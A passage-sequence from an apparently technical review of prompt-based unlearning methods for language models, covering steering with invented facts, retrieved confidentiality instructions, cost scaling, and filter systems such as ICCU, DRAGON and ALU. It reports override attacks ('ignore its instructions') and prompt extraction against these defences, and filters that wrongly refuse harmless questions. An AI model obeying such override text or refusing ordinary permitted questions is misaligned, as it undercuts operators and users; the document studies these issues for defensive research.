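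Writing a complete account probably also works better than changing one name. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving details that still fitted the original, and models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent passages written around the false answer, and models followed the document about 96% of the time. The experiments differed in other ways, and Jeripity Venkata didn't directly test whether the way the documents were written explains the results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some support from fine-tuning, where researchers train false facts into the weights. Consistency with the invented story and direct statements of the false fact mattered much more than how realistic the documents looked, and the apparent credibility of their sources made little difference.

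A false sentence about someone's employer or home town might work less often than the near-perfect rates for film directors suggest, because these personal facts can change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are open to dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect, but tested mostly stable facts.

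### Retrieval with nothing invented

The method with the highest success rates uses no false information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who tested ICUL on 100 Wikipedia topics, designed it to store entries about the topics to forget in a searchable knowledge base. When a question matches an entry, the system adds that entry to the prompt.

Each entry combines a true description of the topic, which helps the search find the entry, with a confidentiality instruction for the model to withhold the topic. The model itself writes the descriptions, by default covering five different aspects of the topic in separate entries. GPT-4o writes the confidentiality instruction that the operator attaches to each description. For Harry Potter, the description summarises J. K. Rowling's series, and the instruction prohibits any content about its characters, plots, places and so on.

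If the request is to forget a single record, the description is the record itself. The paper's example is an entry for a woman called Emily Johnson, which contains her home address and email followed by a request to keep them secret. As with ICUL, the operator has to store the data that someone wanted deleted.

On the same 500 questions where ICUL failed, the method succeeded 99.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 99.5% on Gemini. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the average as 99.3%. Rephrasing the questions lowered each rate by only 0.2 percentage points. GPT-4o again judged the answers. A refusal on copyright grounds could count as a success, although a model that had never read about Harry Potter wouldn't know there was any copyright to protect. The 99.3% therefore measures how well the method withholds information, and is weak evidence that the system resembles a retrained model.

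It also depends on the search. Let *h* be the share of questions for which the search finds the right entry, *s* the success rate when it does, and *m* the success rate when it doesn't. Then

success = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *m*.

When the search doesn't find the right entry, the model receives an ordinary question and usually answers it, so *m* is close to zero and overall success can't be much higher than *h*. In the main test, GPT-4o did the search and found the right entry every time. In a second test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues used RAG-Flow, a ready-made retrieval system, with a DeepSeek model. The search found the right entry for 96.2% of the questions, and the method succeeded on 95.3%. If *m* was zero, the instruction worked about 99% of the time when it was retrieved, and the search caused about four in five failures.

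They also tested each part of the entry separately on Llama-2-7b-chat, averaging over single records and whole topics:

| What the entry contains | Search finds it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Instruction only | 19.4% | 22.5% |
| Both | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The search nearly always finds a description, but a true description doesn't lead the model to withhold what it knows. An instruction alone contains too little about the topic for the search to find it. The descriptions in this test were accurate, so the 5.2% is not evidence against steering with fictitious data.

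GPT-4o is an expensive search tool, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried two others. Self-RAG found the right entry 98.2% of the time and Contriever 97.6%. They missed it when the question, like the one about Michelangelo's ceiling, didn't contain the topic's name. Since they missed so few questions, the test probably contained few indirect ones, and real users may ask more.

The information also remained available to anyone who could override the instruction. On Llama-2-7b-chat, success was 83.5% against an attacker who told the model to ignore its instructions but knew nothing about the stored entry, and 20.2% against one who knew the whole entry.

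### Does a replaced fact change its consequences?

Unlike a refusal, an invented fact has to be consistent with the model's other answers. Research on knowledge editing, which tries to replace particular facts in a model's answers, has studied this problem. Most editing methods change the weights, but in-context knowledge editing puts the new fact in the prompt, after words such as "Imagine that", so it closely resembles steering with fictitious data.

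*RIPPLECOT* (2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks the model to imagine that Ellie Kemper wrote Stephen King's novel *Misery*. If the model is then asked about the citizenship of the book's author, it should answer "British", the nationality the example gives Kemper, instead of "American". The model has to take the author from the prompt and the nationality from its own memory, just as it has to combine the chapel's false location with a true fact about Florence.

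Researchers call these knock-on changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for them and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make the related changes. A simple in-context method did best, which is encouraging for prompting. But the test covered one edit at a time and didn't check whether distant, unrelated facts stayed the same. An operator with many deletion requests would need a method that can handle many edits together and leave unrelated facts unchanged. *ChainEdit* (2025) still described logical generalisation, in which the model has to fit the new fact into a chain of reasoning, as the most challenging category. RIPPLECOT tries to improve this by adding reasoning steps to the prompt.

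These editing tests don't directly measure leaks, because they count any answer other than the new one as a failure, including "I don't know". For unlearning, "I don't know" is harmless, and only an answer based on the old fact is a leak. A high failure rate in editing could therefore mean many leaks or very few.

Making a model more consistent with the false information protects the hidden fact by making more of the model's answers false. If the model applies a false location to every related question, it will also give the wrong river and the wrong directions from the airport.

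### The cost to honesty

A system that works as intended gives its users false answers without telling them the answers are false. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearners Can Lie* that unlearning should meet a standard of honesty, under which a model stays accurate and honest about what it keeps and consistently acknowledges its limits when asked about what it has forgotten. Replacing a forgotten fact with a made-up one fails this standard, and they consider it more misleading than admitting uncertainty.

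Their experiments cover methods that change the weights, where fabrication is usually a side effect. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks, one unlearned model made up a description of it. With fictitious data steering, the operator produces the false answer deliberately, so the objection is stronger.

A false answer isn't necessarily a departure from the ideal, because a retrained model might also guess wrongly. False answers can also conceal information better than refusals. Someone who asks where a private person was born and gets a confidentiality notice learns that there is something to find, whereas an invented birthplace raises no suspicion. But a retrained model would often be unsure, whereas a model given an invented passage has a definite answer to repeat. When the subject is a real person, the operator has also created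 a false statement about them, which may do more harm than the true one did.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) criticises ICUL for causing hallucinated answers and instead trains a model to reply that it "forgot" when the prompt marks information for forgetting. An operator with API-only access can't train the model this way, but can prompt it to refuse openly. Users then know that they haven't received an answer and can look elsewhere.

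## Why does the cost grow with the number of things to forget?

Flipped labels, invented facts and instructions to refuse all add a running cost, because the operator has to supply them with every query. If the prompt holds the complete list of things to forget, the operator pays for the whole list even when the query is unrelated to anything on it.

### The cost of one more item

An ICUL prompt has *K* items to forget and *L* correctly labelled examples. If each of them takes up *t* tokens and the query takes up *q*, the model reads

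(*K* + *L*) × *t* + *q*

tokens for every query. Without unlearning it would read only *q*.

Suppose each item and each query is 50 tokens long, or roughly 40 words, and the operator uses six correct examples, the most that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. At $2 per million input tokens, a product that answers 100,000 queries a day would have these costs:

| Items to forget | Tokens per query | Tokens per day | Input cost per day |
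|---|---|---|---|
| None (no ICUL) | 50 | 5 million | $10 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 135 million | $270 |
| 1,000 | 50,350 | 5.0 billion | $10,070 |
| 10,000 | 500,350 | 50.0 billion | $100,070 |

In November 2026, two mid-priced models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, each cost $2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page.

Each item adds $10 a day to the cost for as long as the product runs. If 10 new requests arrive every day and none expires, the list costs about $6.7 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. Total spending grows with the square of time because the list keeps getting longer and the operator pays for every item on it each day.

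These figures may be too low, because they assume only six correct examples however many items are forgotten. With 1,000 items to forget, more than 99% of the examples in the prompt would have wrong labels. ICUL needed at least four correct examples to hide a single film review without overcorrecting, and its loss of accuracy on SQuAD suggests that wrong answers in the prompt do more harm on harder tasks. If every forgotten item needed four correct examples, the bill for 1,000 items would be about $50,000 a day. Pawelczyk and colleagues stopped at 20 items, so their results don't show how *L* has to grow with the number of items.

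### Paying once instead

The alternative is to pay once to change the weights. If that costs *U*, and each input token costs *p*, the update becomes cheaper than the list after

*U* / [(*K* + *L*) × *t* × *p*]

queries, assuming that the updated model costs the same to run.

OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, an older model that customers could fine-tune, give a rough idea of this number. Training costs $25 per million tokens, and the fine-tuned model costs $3 per million input tokens. Suppose an operator trains it to decline questions about 1,000 items, adds 1,000 ordinary examples to protect its other answers, and goes through all 2,000 examples five times. That is 500,000 training tokens, or $12.50. An ICUL prompt for the same 1,000 items adds 15 cents to every query, so the savings from dropping the prompt cover the training cost after about 83 queries, or 72 seconds at 100,000 queries a day.

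The length of the list hardly affects the break-even point, since a longer list makes both the training and the prompt more expensive. For 10,000 items, the break-even point is also 83 queries. Engineering time would add far more to *U* than the training fee does. But even if the update cost $10,000 in total, this product would break even for 1,000 items in less than a day.

Barez and colleagues point out, though, that when requests arrive one after another, each weight change starts from a model that earlier changes have already degraded, and the losses add up. Deleting an entry from a prompt does no such damage. Many customers also no longer have the option of changing the weights. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and allows existing ones to continue only "for the coming months".

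Barez and colleagues also warn, though without giving figures, that in-context methods can need even more computation than fine-tuning, which researchers often avoid because they lack the resources for it. This is because the model has to process the examples again whenever the operator selects new ones for a query. They cite Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* found that fine-tuning a small set of weights was more accurate than putting worked examples in the prompt and took much less computation to run. Liu and colleagues were teaching models new tasks, not making them forget, but the same argument about computation applies.

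### Cheap deletion and more expensive answers

In-context learning can also allow deletion with very little computation, if the operator plans for it from the start. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, put a few of a company's records in the prompt as worked examples instead of fine-tuning the model on the company's records. To delete a record, the company chooses the examples again as if that record had never existed. The unlearning is exact because the weights never contained the company's data.

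A varied set of examples tends to work better in a prompt. To choose one, a method called ERASE converts each record into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, sorts the records into as many groups as the prompt has examples, and picks the record nearest the centre of each group. Deleting a record could shift the centres and force the operator to sort everything again, so ERASE rounds the centres to a coarse grid, which one deletion rarely changes. On average, the work per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the model or the dataset.

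The operator pays for this in longer prompts. An earlier version of the paper, *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (2024), calculates how many queries per deletion request it takes before the longer prompts cost more than fine-tuning a model and retraining it after each deletion:

(retraining cost − ERASE deletion cost) / (ERASE query cost − fine-tuned query cost).

On a set of questions about sports, retraining took about 71 trillion arithmetic operations and an ERASE deletion practically none. A query took 7.0 billion operations on the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. ERASE was therefore cheaper up to about 5,200 queries per deletion request. With four examples, which gave the best accuracy, the limit was about 2,600. On a task with long dialogues, the same cost figures put the limit for two examples at only about 440. (The paper's table prints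 40, apparently a slip.)

If a product handles 100,000 queries a day, two-example ERASE uses less compute than fine-tuning only if more than 19 deletion requests arrive each day. This assumes that the company retrains separately for each request. Muresanu and colleagues note that batching requests favours fine-tuning, because one retraining run can serve all of them. If the company retrained every night, fine-tuning would use less compute above 5,200 queries a day, however many people had asked for deletion.

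The older approach of training separate sub-models on shards of the data has the same trade-off. With four sub-models, retraining took about a fifth as much computation, but each query took four times as much because all four had to answer it. It is an open question whether every method that reduces the computation needed for deletion must increase the computation needed for answers.

ERASE doesn't solve ICUL's problem, because deleting a record from the prompt has no effect on what the model's weights learned from it during pretraining. For each deletion request, ERASE removes the record from the company's data and keeps the prompt the same length, while ICUL adds the record to the prompt and leaves it there.

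### Caching, cheaper tokens and longer prompts

Prompt caching is the best way to reduce the cost of repeating the list with every query. The provider saves the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when later prompts begin with the same text. This works well for ICUL because the list comes first and only the query at the end changes. Caching also directly addresses Barez and colleagues' objection, provided the operator keeps the same examples for every query.

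The discount has grown quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price to read cached tokens. By November 2026 it charged a twentieth for Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable public model. For the same product as before, caching changes the daily cost of input as follows:

| Items to forget | Sonnet 5.5, no caching | Sonnet 5.5, cached list | Haiku 5.5, cached list |
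|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $270 | $23 | $2 |
| 1,000 | $10,070 | $513 | $51 |
| 10,000 | $100,070 | $5,013 | $2,504 |

The table leaves out the fee for caching the list, which is small for a busy product. Anthropic keeps a cached prompt for five minutes by default, and caching 10,000 items again every five minutes on Sonnet 5.5 would add about $360 a day. A product with little traffic benefits less from caching. In October 2026, Google charged $4.50 an hour for each million tokens cached for its third-generation Gemini Pro model, plus a tenth of the input price each time they were used. At that rate, caching 1,000 items saves money only with at least three queries an hour.

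Caching reduces the cost of each added item, but the total still rises with every item, sometimes more than proportionally. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which happens at about 2,000 items. This surcharge is why ten times as many items cost 49 times as much in the last column. In September 2026, OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra also listed double input rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, but the company's November price list has no such tier.

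Ordinary token prices are falling too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous version, but a list that grows by a quarter cancels that saving. Caching and small models together save much more, cutting the daily bill for 1,000 items from about $10,000 to $51. For a list of that size, cost is no longer a strong argument against ICUL, although changing the weights would still be cheaper for anyone able to do it.

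Space is also less of a limit. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. That would fit about 18,400 items of 50 tokens, or about 1,800 records of 500 tokens, with no room for a longer conversation or any documents. The 1,425 film reviews that Bhaila and colleagues wanted a model to forget would fit easily. But Anthropic's *Context windows* guide warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. It also says that cached text takes up as much of the window as any other text.

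### Does the model use the whole list?

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many simple rules a model can follow at once. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19.

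Larger models can handle more, but they also have limits. In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, models had to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions. Some of the strongest models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. An operator using a model like that could add requests for months without visible problems, and then many of them could fail at about the same time.

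Models are less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grows, partly because small failure rates compound. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, in different formats and positions. According to Kutomanov's summary, by 80 rules almost no answer from any of the models followed all of them. Even a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested up to ten instructions and found that the share of answers following every instruction fell steadily, while the success rate for individual instructions declined less.

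A question about a forgotten person usually needs only one entry from the list, so the success rate on individual instructions is the better guide. Even that rate may underestimate how well a model can use a forget list, because the tests require it to follow many rules in the same answer. With a forget list, it mostly has to find the right entry and ignore the rest.

NoLiMa, another test in Kutomanov's review, comes closer to this. The model has to find a single fact in a long text using a question that shares no words with that fact, much as a question about Michelangelo's ceiling shares no words with an entry for the Sistine Chapel. Thirteen models did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, about the length of a 640-item list, 11 of them fell below half their short-text scores. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

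Similar entries can also interfere with one another. Wang and Sun, whose experiment Kutomanov describes, gave models a stream of updates to labelled values and asked for the latest value under each label. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two labels but scored below 5% with 46, even though the text was not any longer. Models with more weights did better, but a longer context window did not help. A list of 1,000 people with invented home towns is also a long series of similar labels and values, so a model might answer with another person's town or with the true one it learned in training.

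An entry's position in the list can also matter. In earlier experiments, models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt. Two people who made the same request could therefore get different protection depending on where the operator listed them.

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and current models can probably handle longer lists. Anthropic's 2026 guide shows that the problem hasn't disappeared. None of the experiments tested forgetting directly, so the number of items a current model can reliably suppress is still unknown. An operator can avoid the long list by retrieving only the entries relevant to each question.

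### Keeping the data people want deleted

In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object that ICUL requires developers to maintain "a growing list of sensitive information". They consider this a violation of privacy rules, though they don't argue the legal point in detail. Like Pawelczyk and colleagues, they warn that an attacker could extract the prompt.

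A request for deletion can make a record easier to steal, because the prompt contains it in plain text, whereas the model might never have repeated it from training. A leak also does more damage as the list grows, since it exposes everyone on the list and shows that they wanted their data removed.

An operator that rents its model also sends the list of things to forget to another company. According to Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, using the model requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring, though some customers can arrange for none. Under the default terms, a person's request to delete their data would cause a second company to store it.

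Steering with fictitious data can reduce the risk of storing the information to be forgotten, but label-flipping can't. With fictitious data, the operator may need to store only a person's name and an invented birthplace, not the true one. For weapons knowledge, a detailed list of the facts to suppress would be useful to an attacker who extracted it. The risk matters less for a published novel, whose contents are already public.

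## Can filters and retrieved rules solve the scaling problem?

With a filter, the system intervenes only when a question or answer seems to involve the forget set. The prompt stays short because the list of things to forget doesn't have to precede every question, but the system depends on the filter to identify the relevant cases correctly.

### Simple prompts and filters

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared very simple prompts and filters with fine-tuning methods on three tasks. They assumed that users are curious but don't try to trick the system.

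The first task was to forget the Harry Potter books. Each model was told to answer as if it had never known the series, and GPT-4 rated its answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. GPT-4 with the same instruction showed less familiarity than any of the Llama-2 models, including the fine-tuned ones. The instruction also damaged unrelated answers. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, while the fine-tuned version scored 55.7%. A filter can limit this damage by adding the instruction only to questions about the material to be forgotten.

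On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, an instruction had no effect at all. Thaker and colleagues therefore added a filter that checked each answer before the user saw it. In one version, GPT-4 or Llama-2-7B received the names of all the authors to forget and had to say whether the answer contained information about any of them. Other versions used a small trained classifier or simply searched for the names. With one exception (Llama-2-7B with two authors, at 82.5%), every version withheld at least 92% of the answers about forgotten authors. They differed much more in how many questions about the other authors still received a correct answer:

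| Filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 75.3% | 9.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Search for names | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 10 names in its prompt, Llama-2-7B blocked almost everything. It did slightly better with 20, so the particular names may matter as well as their number. GPT-4 did not have this problem, which suggests that lists of this length are a problem only for weak models. But GPT-4 had generated the TOFU authors, which may have helped it.

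The name search did so well because nearly every TOFU question is about one author and includes that author's name. Thaker and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should be harder. The name search is a useful baseline for the methods that follow, since a method that needs several models should at least do better than a text search.

On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the filter checked the question instead of the answer, because the answer is a single letter. It used Llama-2-7B to classify whether the question concerned a topic such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a college exam. If the question was on such a topic but unsuitable for an exam, the system instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 31.2% for RMU, the weight-changing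 method introduced with WMDP. On chemistry, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while RMU had no effect. MMLU scores were almost equal, at 56.6% with the filter and 57.1% with RMU.

Thaker and colleagues warned that such guardrails may become less effective and less efficient as the number of items grows, and that fine-tuning may be better when there are many requests.

### Storing rules and retrieving a few

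Pan and Wang designed ICCU (in-context continual unlearning) for requests that keep arriving. It processes each request once, in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns every question in the forget set into a list of numbers (a vector), as in ERASE.
2. A standard clustering method sorts the vectors into groups and computes the centre of each group.
3. A language model reads some questions from each group and writes one rule that describes them. One rule for the biosecurity questions covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents".
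4. The operator stores each rule with its centre and deletes the questions.

A new request adds rules without changing the old ones, so the order of requests doesn't affect the final set. To cancel a request, the operator deletes its rules.

When a user asks a question *x*, the embedding model turns it into a vector *e*. ICCU then computes the average distance from *e* to the *k* nearest centres:

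*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ (1 − *e* · *c*),

where the sum runs over those *k* centres *c*. All vectors have length 1, so *e* · *c* is 1 when the question points in exactly the same direction as the centre and close to 0 when they have little in common. If *d*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*, the main model answers as usual. Otherwise a language model, acting as a judge, reads the question with the rules of the *m* nearest centres and decides whether any rule matches. In the main experiments *k* is 1 and *m* is 3, so the judge reads three rules whether the store holds 30 or 30,000.

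Suppose an operator has processed a request to forget Jaime Vasquez, one of TOFU's invented authors, and *τ* is 0.35. With made-up but plausible numbers, three questions could go as follows:

| Question | *e* · *c* for the nearest centre | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Jaime Vasquez born? | 0.82 | 0.18 | The judge finds a matching rule and the system refuses |
| When was Gabriel García Márquez born? | 0.70 | 0.30 | The judge finds no match and the model answers |
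| How long should I boil an egg? | 0.35 | 0.65 | The model answers without the judge |

If *k* were 3 and the next two centres had values of 0.74 and 0.60, the first question's distance would be (0.18 + 0.26 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.28, and the question would still go to the judge.

The system has a judge because distance alone can't reliably separate questions on similar topics, such as García Márquez's birth date and Vasquez's. The distance check saves time by limiting which questions go to the judge. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, checking an MMLU question took 45 milliseconds on average, compared with 139 when every question went to the judge.

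Pan and Wang also tested a version that makes only one call to the main model. The prompt includes the three rules, and the model writes both a verdict and an answer. If the verdict is a match, the program replaces the answer with a refusal before the user sees it.

Deleting the questions partly answers the objection that unlearning by prompt requires a growing file of sensitive data. Pan and Wang write that nobody can recover the original questions from the rules and centres, but they don't report a test of this. A rule for recognising questions about one private person presumably has to name or describe that person.

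### How much better is it?

This table shows how often each filter refused WMDP questions, which it should, and MMLU questions, which it should not, with Qwen3-14B as the judge:

| Filter | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from Thaker and colleagues | 47.0% | 59.6% | 75.7% | 28.4% |
| ICCU | 96.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 3.3% |

ICCU is clearly better here, but several details make the gap look larger than it probably is. The older filter's performance depends heavily on its judge. In *DRAGON*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a version with GPT-4o as the judge, and it caught 93.1% of the biosecurity questions, 97.5% of the cybersecurity questions and all of the chemistry questions. But this version asked only whether a question would suit a college exam in biology or computer science, so it could also block harmless chemistry questions. They don't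 report how many harmless questions it blocked.

Pan and Wang also wrote ICCU's rules from the same WMDP questions they used to test it. The 96.0% result therefore measures performance on questions the rules summarise, and a new question about the same dangerous topic could be harder to catch.

ICCU's performance can also depend on the number of groups. With one embedding model, it refused between 66.9% and 93.9% of chemistry questions across ten choices of this number, which doesn't support Pan and Wang's description of ICCU as robust to it. Their main results appear to use the choice that gave 93.9%. The distance check passed nearly all the questions to the judge, so most of the missed refusals happened at the judge, probably because some rules described their questions badly. An operator could find such failures by testing the rules before deleting the questions.

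The threshold raises a similar concern. The paper describes *τ* as the distance within which 95% of a request's own questions fall, or the largest such distance if there are several requests. One request with widely scattered questions therefore loosens the check for all of them. But in most of the appendix results, the distance check passes exactly 5.0% of MMLU questions and often more than 99% of the forget set. This suggests that Pan and Wang loosened the threshold further until 5% of MMLU questions passed. If so, they set the threshold partly with the same MMLU questions they later used to evaluate it.

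Combining two checks also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With Llama-3-8B, the distance check alone wrongly refused 5.0% of MMLU questions, and the judge alone wrongly refused 27.4%. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly refuse about 1.4% of the questions, but the actual overlap was 3.1% because the judge is most likely to err on questions close to a forbidden topic. It wrongly refused about 62% of the MMLU questions that the distance check flagged.

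ICCU has a clearer advantage over methods that change the weights, at least when requests arrive one after another. Pan and Wang processed the three WMDP subjects in sequence on Qwen3-14B. The model's MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 73.3% with the one-call version of ICCU, to 61.9% with O³ (a weight-changing method designed for repeated requests), and to 59.9% with RMU. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 79.6% to 28.9% with ICCU and to 25.6% with O³. ICCU's score is close to the 25% expected from guessing partly because the program is designed to pick a random letter whenever a rule matches.

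### Longer lists and other languages

Pan and Wang tested a longer sequence by splitting 100 TOFU authors into 20 requests of five each. By the end, the store held 400 rules. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by no more than 2 percentage points as later ones arrived. The average rate over all 20 requests was about 98%, and the lowest was 93%.

False refusals did increase. After the first request, ICCU refused 2% of the questions about the 100 authors it was supposed to leave alone, and from the twelfth request on it mostly refused 5%. This is probably because each new centre covers a little more of the question space, so a question about one of these authors is more likely to fall near a centre. The rate levelled off within this test, but 100 authors is a small number for a product with public users.

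The main TOFU results need careful reading because their forget and retain sets overlap. Pan and Wang processed requests to forget 2, 10 and 20 authors before measuring anything. The retain set for the two-author task contains every other author, including at least 18 of the 20 in the last request. The system should therefore have refused at least 360 of the set's 3,960 questions, or 9.1%, when it was tested. These questions account for most of the "nearly 10%" of retained questions that the trained classifier appeared to refuse wrongly on that task. On the 20-author task, the classifier wrongly refused no retained questions, and ICCU wrongly refused 0.6%.

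On that same task, ICCU refused 92.5% of the questions about forgotten authors. Thaker and colleagues achieved almost exactly the same result by searching answers for names, with no false refusals. The two experiments used different models and measured slightly different things, but ICCU has no obvious advantage on English questions that contain a name.

Its advantage shows when the wording changes, as in the two-author test described earlier. On the 20-author task, its refusal rate stayed between 92.5% and 94.5% for paraphrases and for questions in French, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Italian. The trained classifier again missed most questions in Portuguese, Russian and Italian.

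In Chinese, ICCU still refused 90.7% of the questions about forgotten authors, but it also refused 27.7% of those about other authors, compared with 4.9% in Russian and 0.6% in English. Pan and Wang attribute the Chinese result to the embedding model, which doesn't separate the two groups of authors well in that language. An operator who tested only questions about forgotten authors would miss these false refusals.

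### A guard that writes instructions

DRAGON, the system that Wang, Liu and colleagues built, also checks the question first, but it then gives the main model tailored instructions on how to respond. For private records, its detector adds three numbers:

score = name match + highest similarity + classifier vote.

The name match is 1 if the question contains the name of a person to forget and 0 otherwise. The similarity measures how close the question is to stored paraphrases of the questions to forget, and the classifier vote is 1 if a small trained model classifies the question as private. DRAGON intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold. A name match alone exceeds any threshold below 1, so it isn't surprising that the detector caught every TOFU question about a forgotten author. The system stores no answers, and it stores paraphrases instead of the original questions, but the operator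 still has to keep the list of names.

If the detector finds a match, a second model, the guard, writes step-by-step reasoning that leads the main model towards a refusal or a safe answer. For private records, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,000 examples to act as the guard. For dangerous knowledge, they used GPT-4o. One guard can serve many main models, including those the operator can reach only through an API.

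On TOFU, DRAGON also supplies invented details about the author in the question, so it is a form of fictitious data steering that begins with a filter. In the paper's illustration, a user asks about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The unguarded model outputs the occupations it learned, florist and game developer. With the invented details in the prompt, its answer changes to writer and police officer.

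On WMDP, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 26.2% on biosecurity and from 46.7% to 27.9% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score stayed at 68.0%. The detector caused most of the drop. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the guard's reasoning with a plain request to answer from the supplied policy, biosecurity accuracy was 32.9%, so the reasoning accounted for less than 7 points of the 47-point drop.

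Every question, including harmless ones, has to wait for the detector, and the guard delays flagged questions further. On TOFU, detection took about 5 milliseconds, and the rest of the processing took about 670 milliseconds for questions about forgotten authors and 43 for questions about other authors. On WMDP and MMLU, detection took between 240 and 320 milliseconds.

### Editing the answer afterwards

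A filter that checks only the question can miss an indirect one, such as the question about Michelangelo's ceiling, even though the answer will probably name the Sistine Chapel. Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, therefore let the model answer freely and edit the result. Their method, ALU, uses four language-model agents, each with its own prompt:

1. The first answers the question with no restrictions.
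2. The second looks for direct or indirect references to anything on the forget list and writes five cleaned versions of the answer.
3. The third, GPT-4o, scores each version from 1 to 5 for how well it removes the reference and how useful it remains.
4. The fourth combines the best versions, or refuses if their average score is too low.

In a test on the Harry Potter books, GPT-4o rated how well each method avoided revealing the forgotten characters. When questions referred to a character only indirectly, such as by asking who taught a certain subject, ALU on Qwen-2.5-14B scored 9.2, the same as for direct questions. The filter from Thaker and colleagues fell from 6.7 to 2.1, and ICUL from 3.5 to 2.2. Translation lowered ALU's score more on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, where it dropped from 8.5 to 6.0.

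ALU solves less of the scaling problem than Sanyal and Mandal claim. They describe its running time as effectively constant and report 36 seconds for 200 targets. ICUL took 9 seconds for 20 targets, 32 for 100 and 61 for 200, so ALU becomes faster somewhere above 100. But ALU's second agent still needs the complete list of targets, which keeps growing, though more slowly than an ICUL prompt because each entry is only a name. An agent also has to process the unrestricted answer to every question, including the harmless ones.

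They also tested ALU with 1,000 targets, of which between 20 and 100 were real and the rest were dummies that never came up. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can find a relevant name in a long list, but not of whether ALU can suppress 1,000 things that the model actually knows. All five methods tested leaked more when real targets were rarer, though ALU's leakage stayed low.

Editing answers can also remove too much. When a chemical compound was on the list, ALU also declined questions only indirectly related to it. The overlap with the correct wording was 0.56 on chemistry answers it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.99 on answers about real people. Sanyal and Mandal consider this behaviour desirable in an unlearning system, but a chemistry student would consider it a fault.

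All three groups report that common attempts to evade a filter had only limited success against their methods. But Xu and colleagues caution that being able to delete entries or keep a model useful doesn't show that the forgotten data has lost its influence.

### Errors per million queries

A filter's errors matter more than its length when the list is long. Suppose a product receives *N* queries, a share *π* of them about the forget set. If the filter catches a share *h* of those and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the rest, then

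wrongly refused = *N* × (1 − *π*) × *f*  
missed = *N* × *π* × (1 − *h*).

Take a million queries, of which 1,000 (0.1%) concern forbidden knowledge. The reported rates on WMDP and MMLU give the following numbers, with each "missed" column assuming that all 1,000 are about that subject:

| Filter | Wrongly refused | Missed, biosecurity | Missed, cybersecurity | Missed, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
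| Thaker and colleagues' filter on Qwen3-14B | 284,000 | 530 | 404 | 243 |
| ICCU on Qwen3-14B | 33,000 | 40 | 57 | 47 |
| DRAGON's detector | 8,800 | 11 | 33 | 17 |

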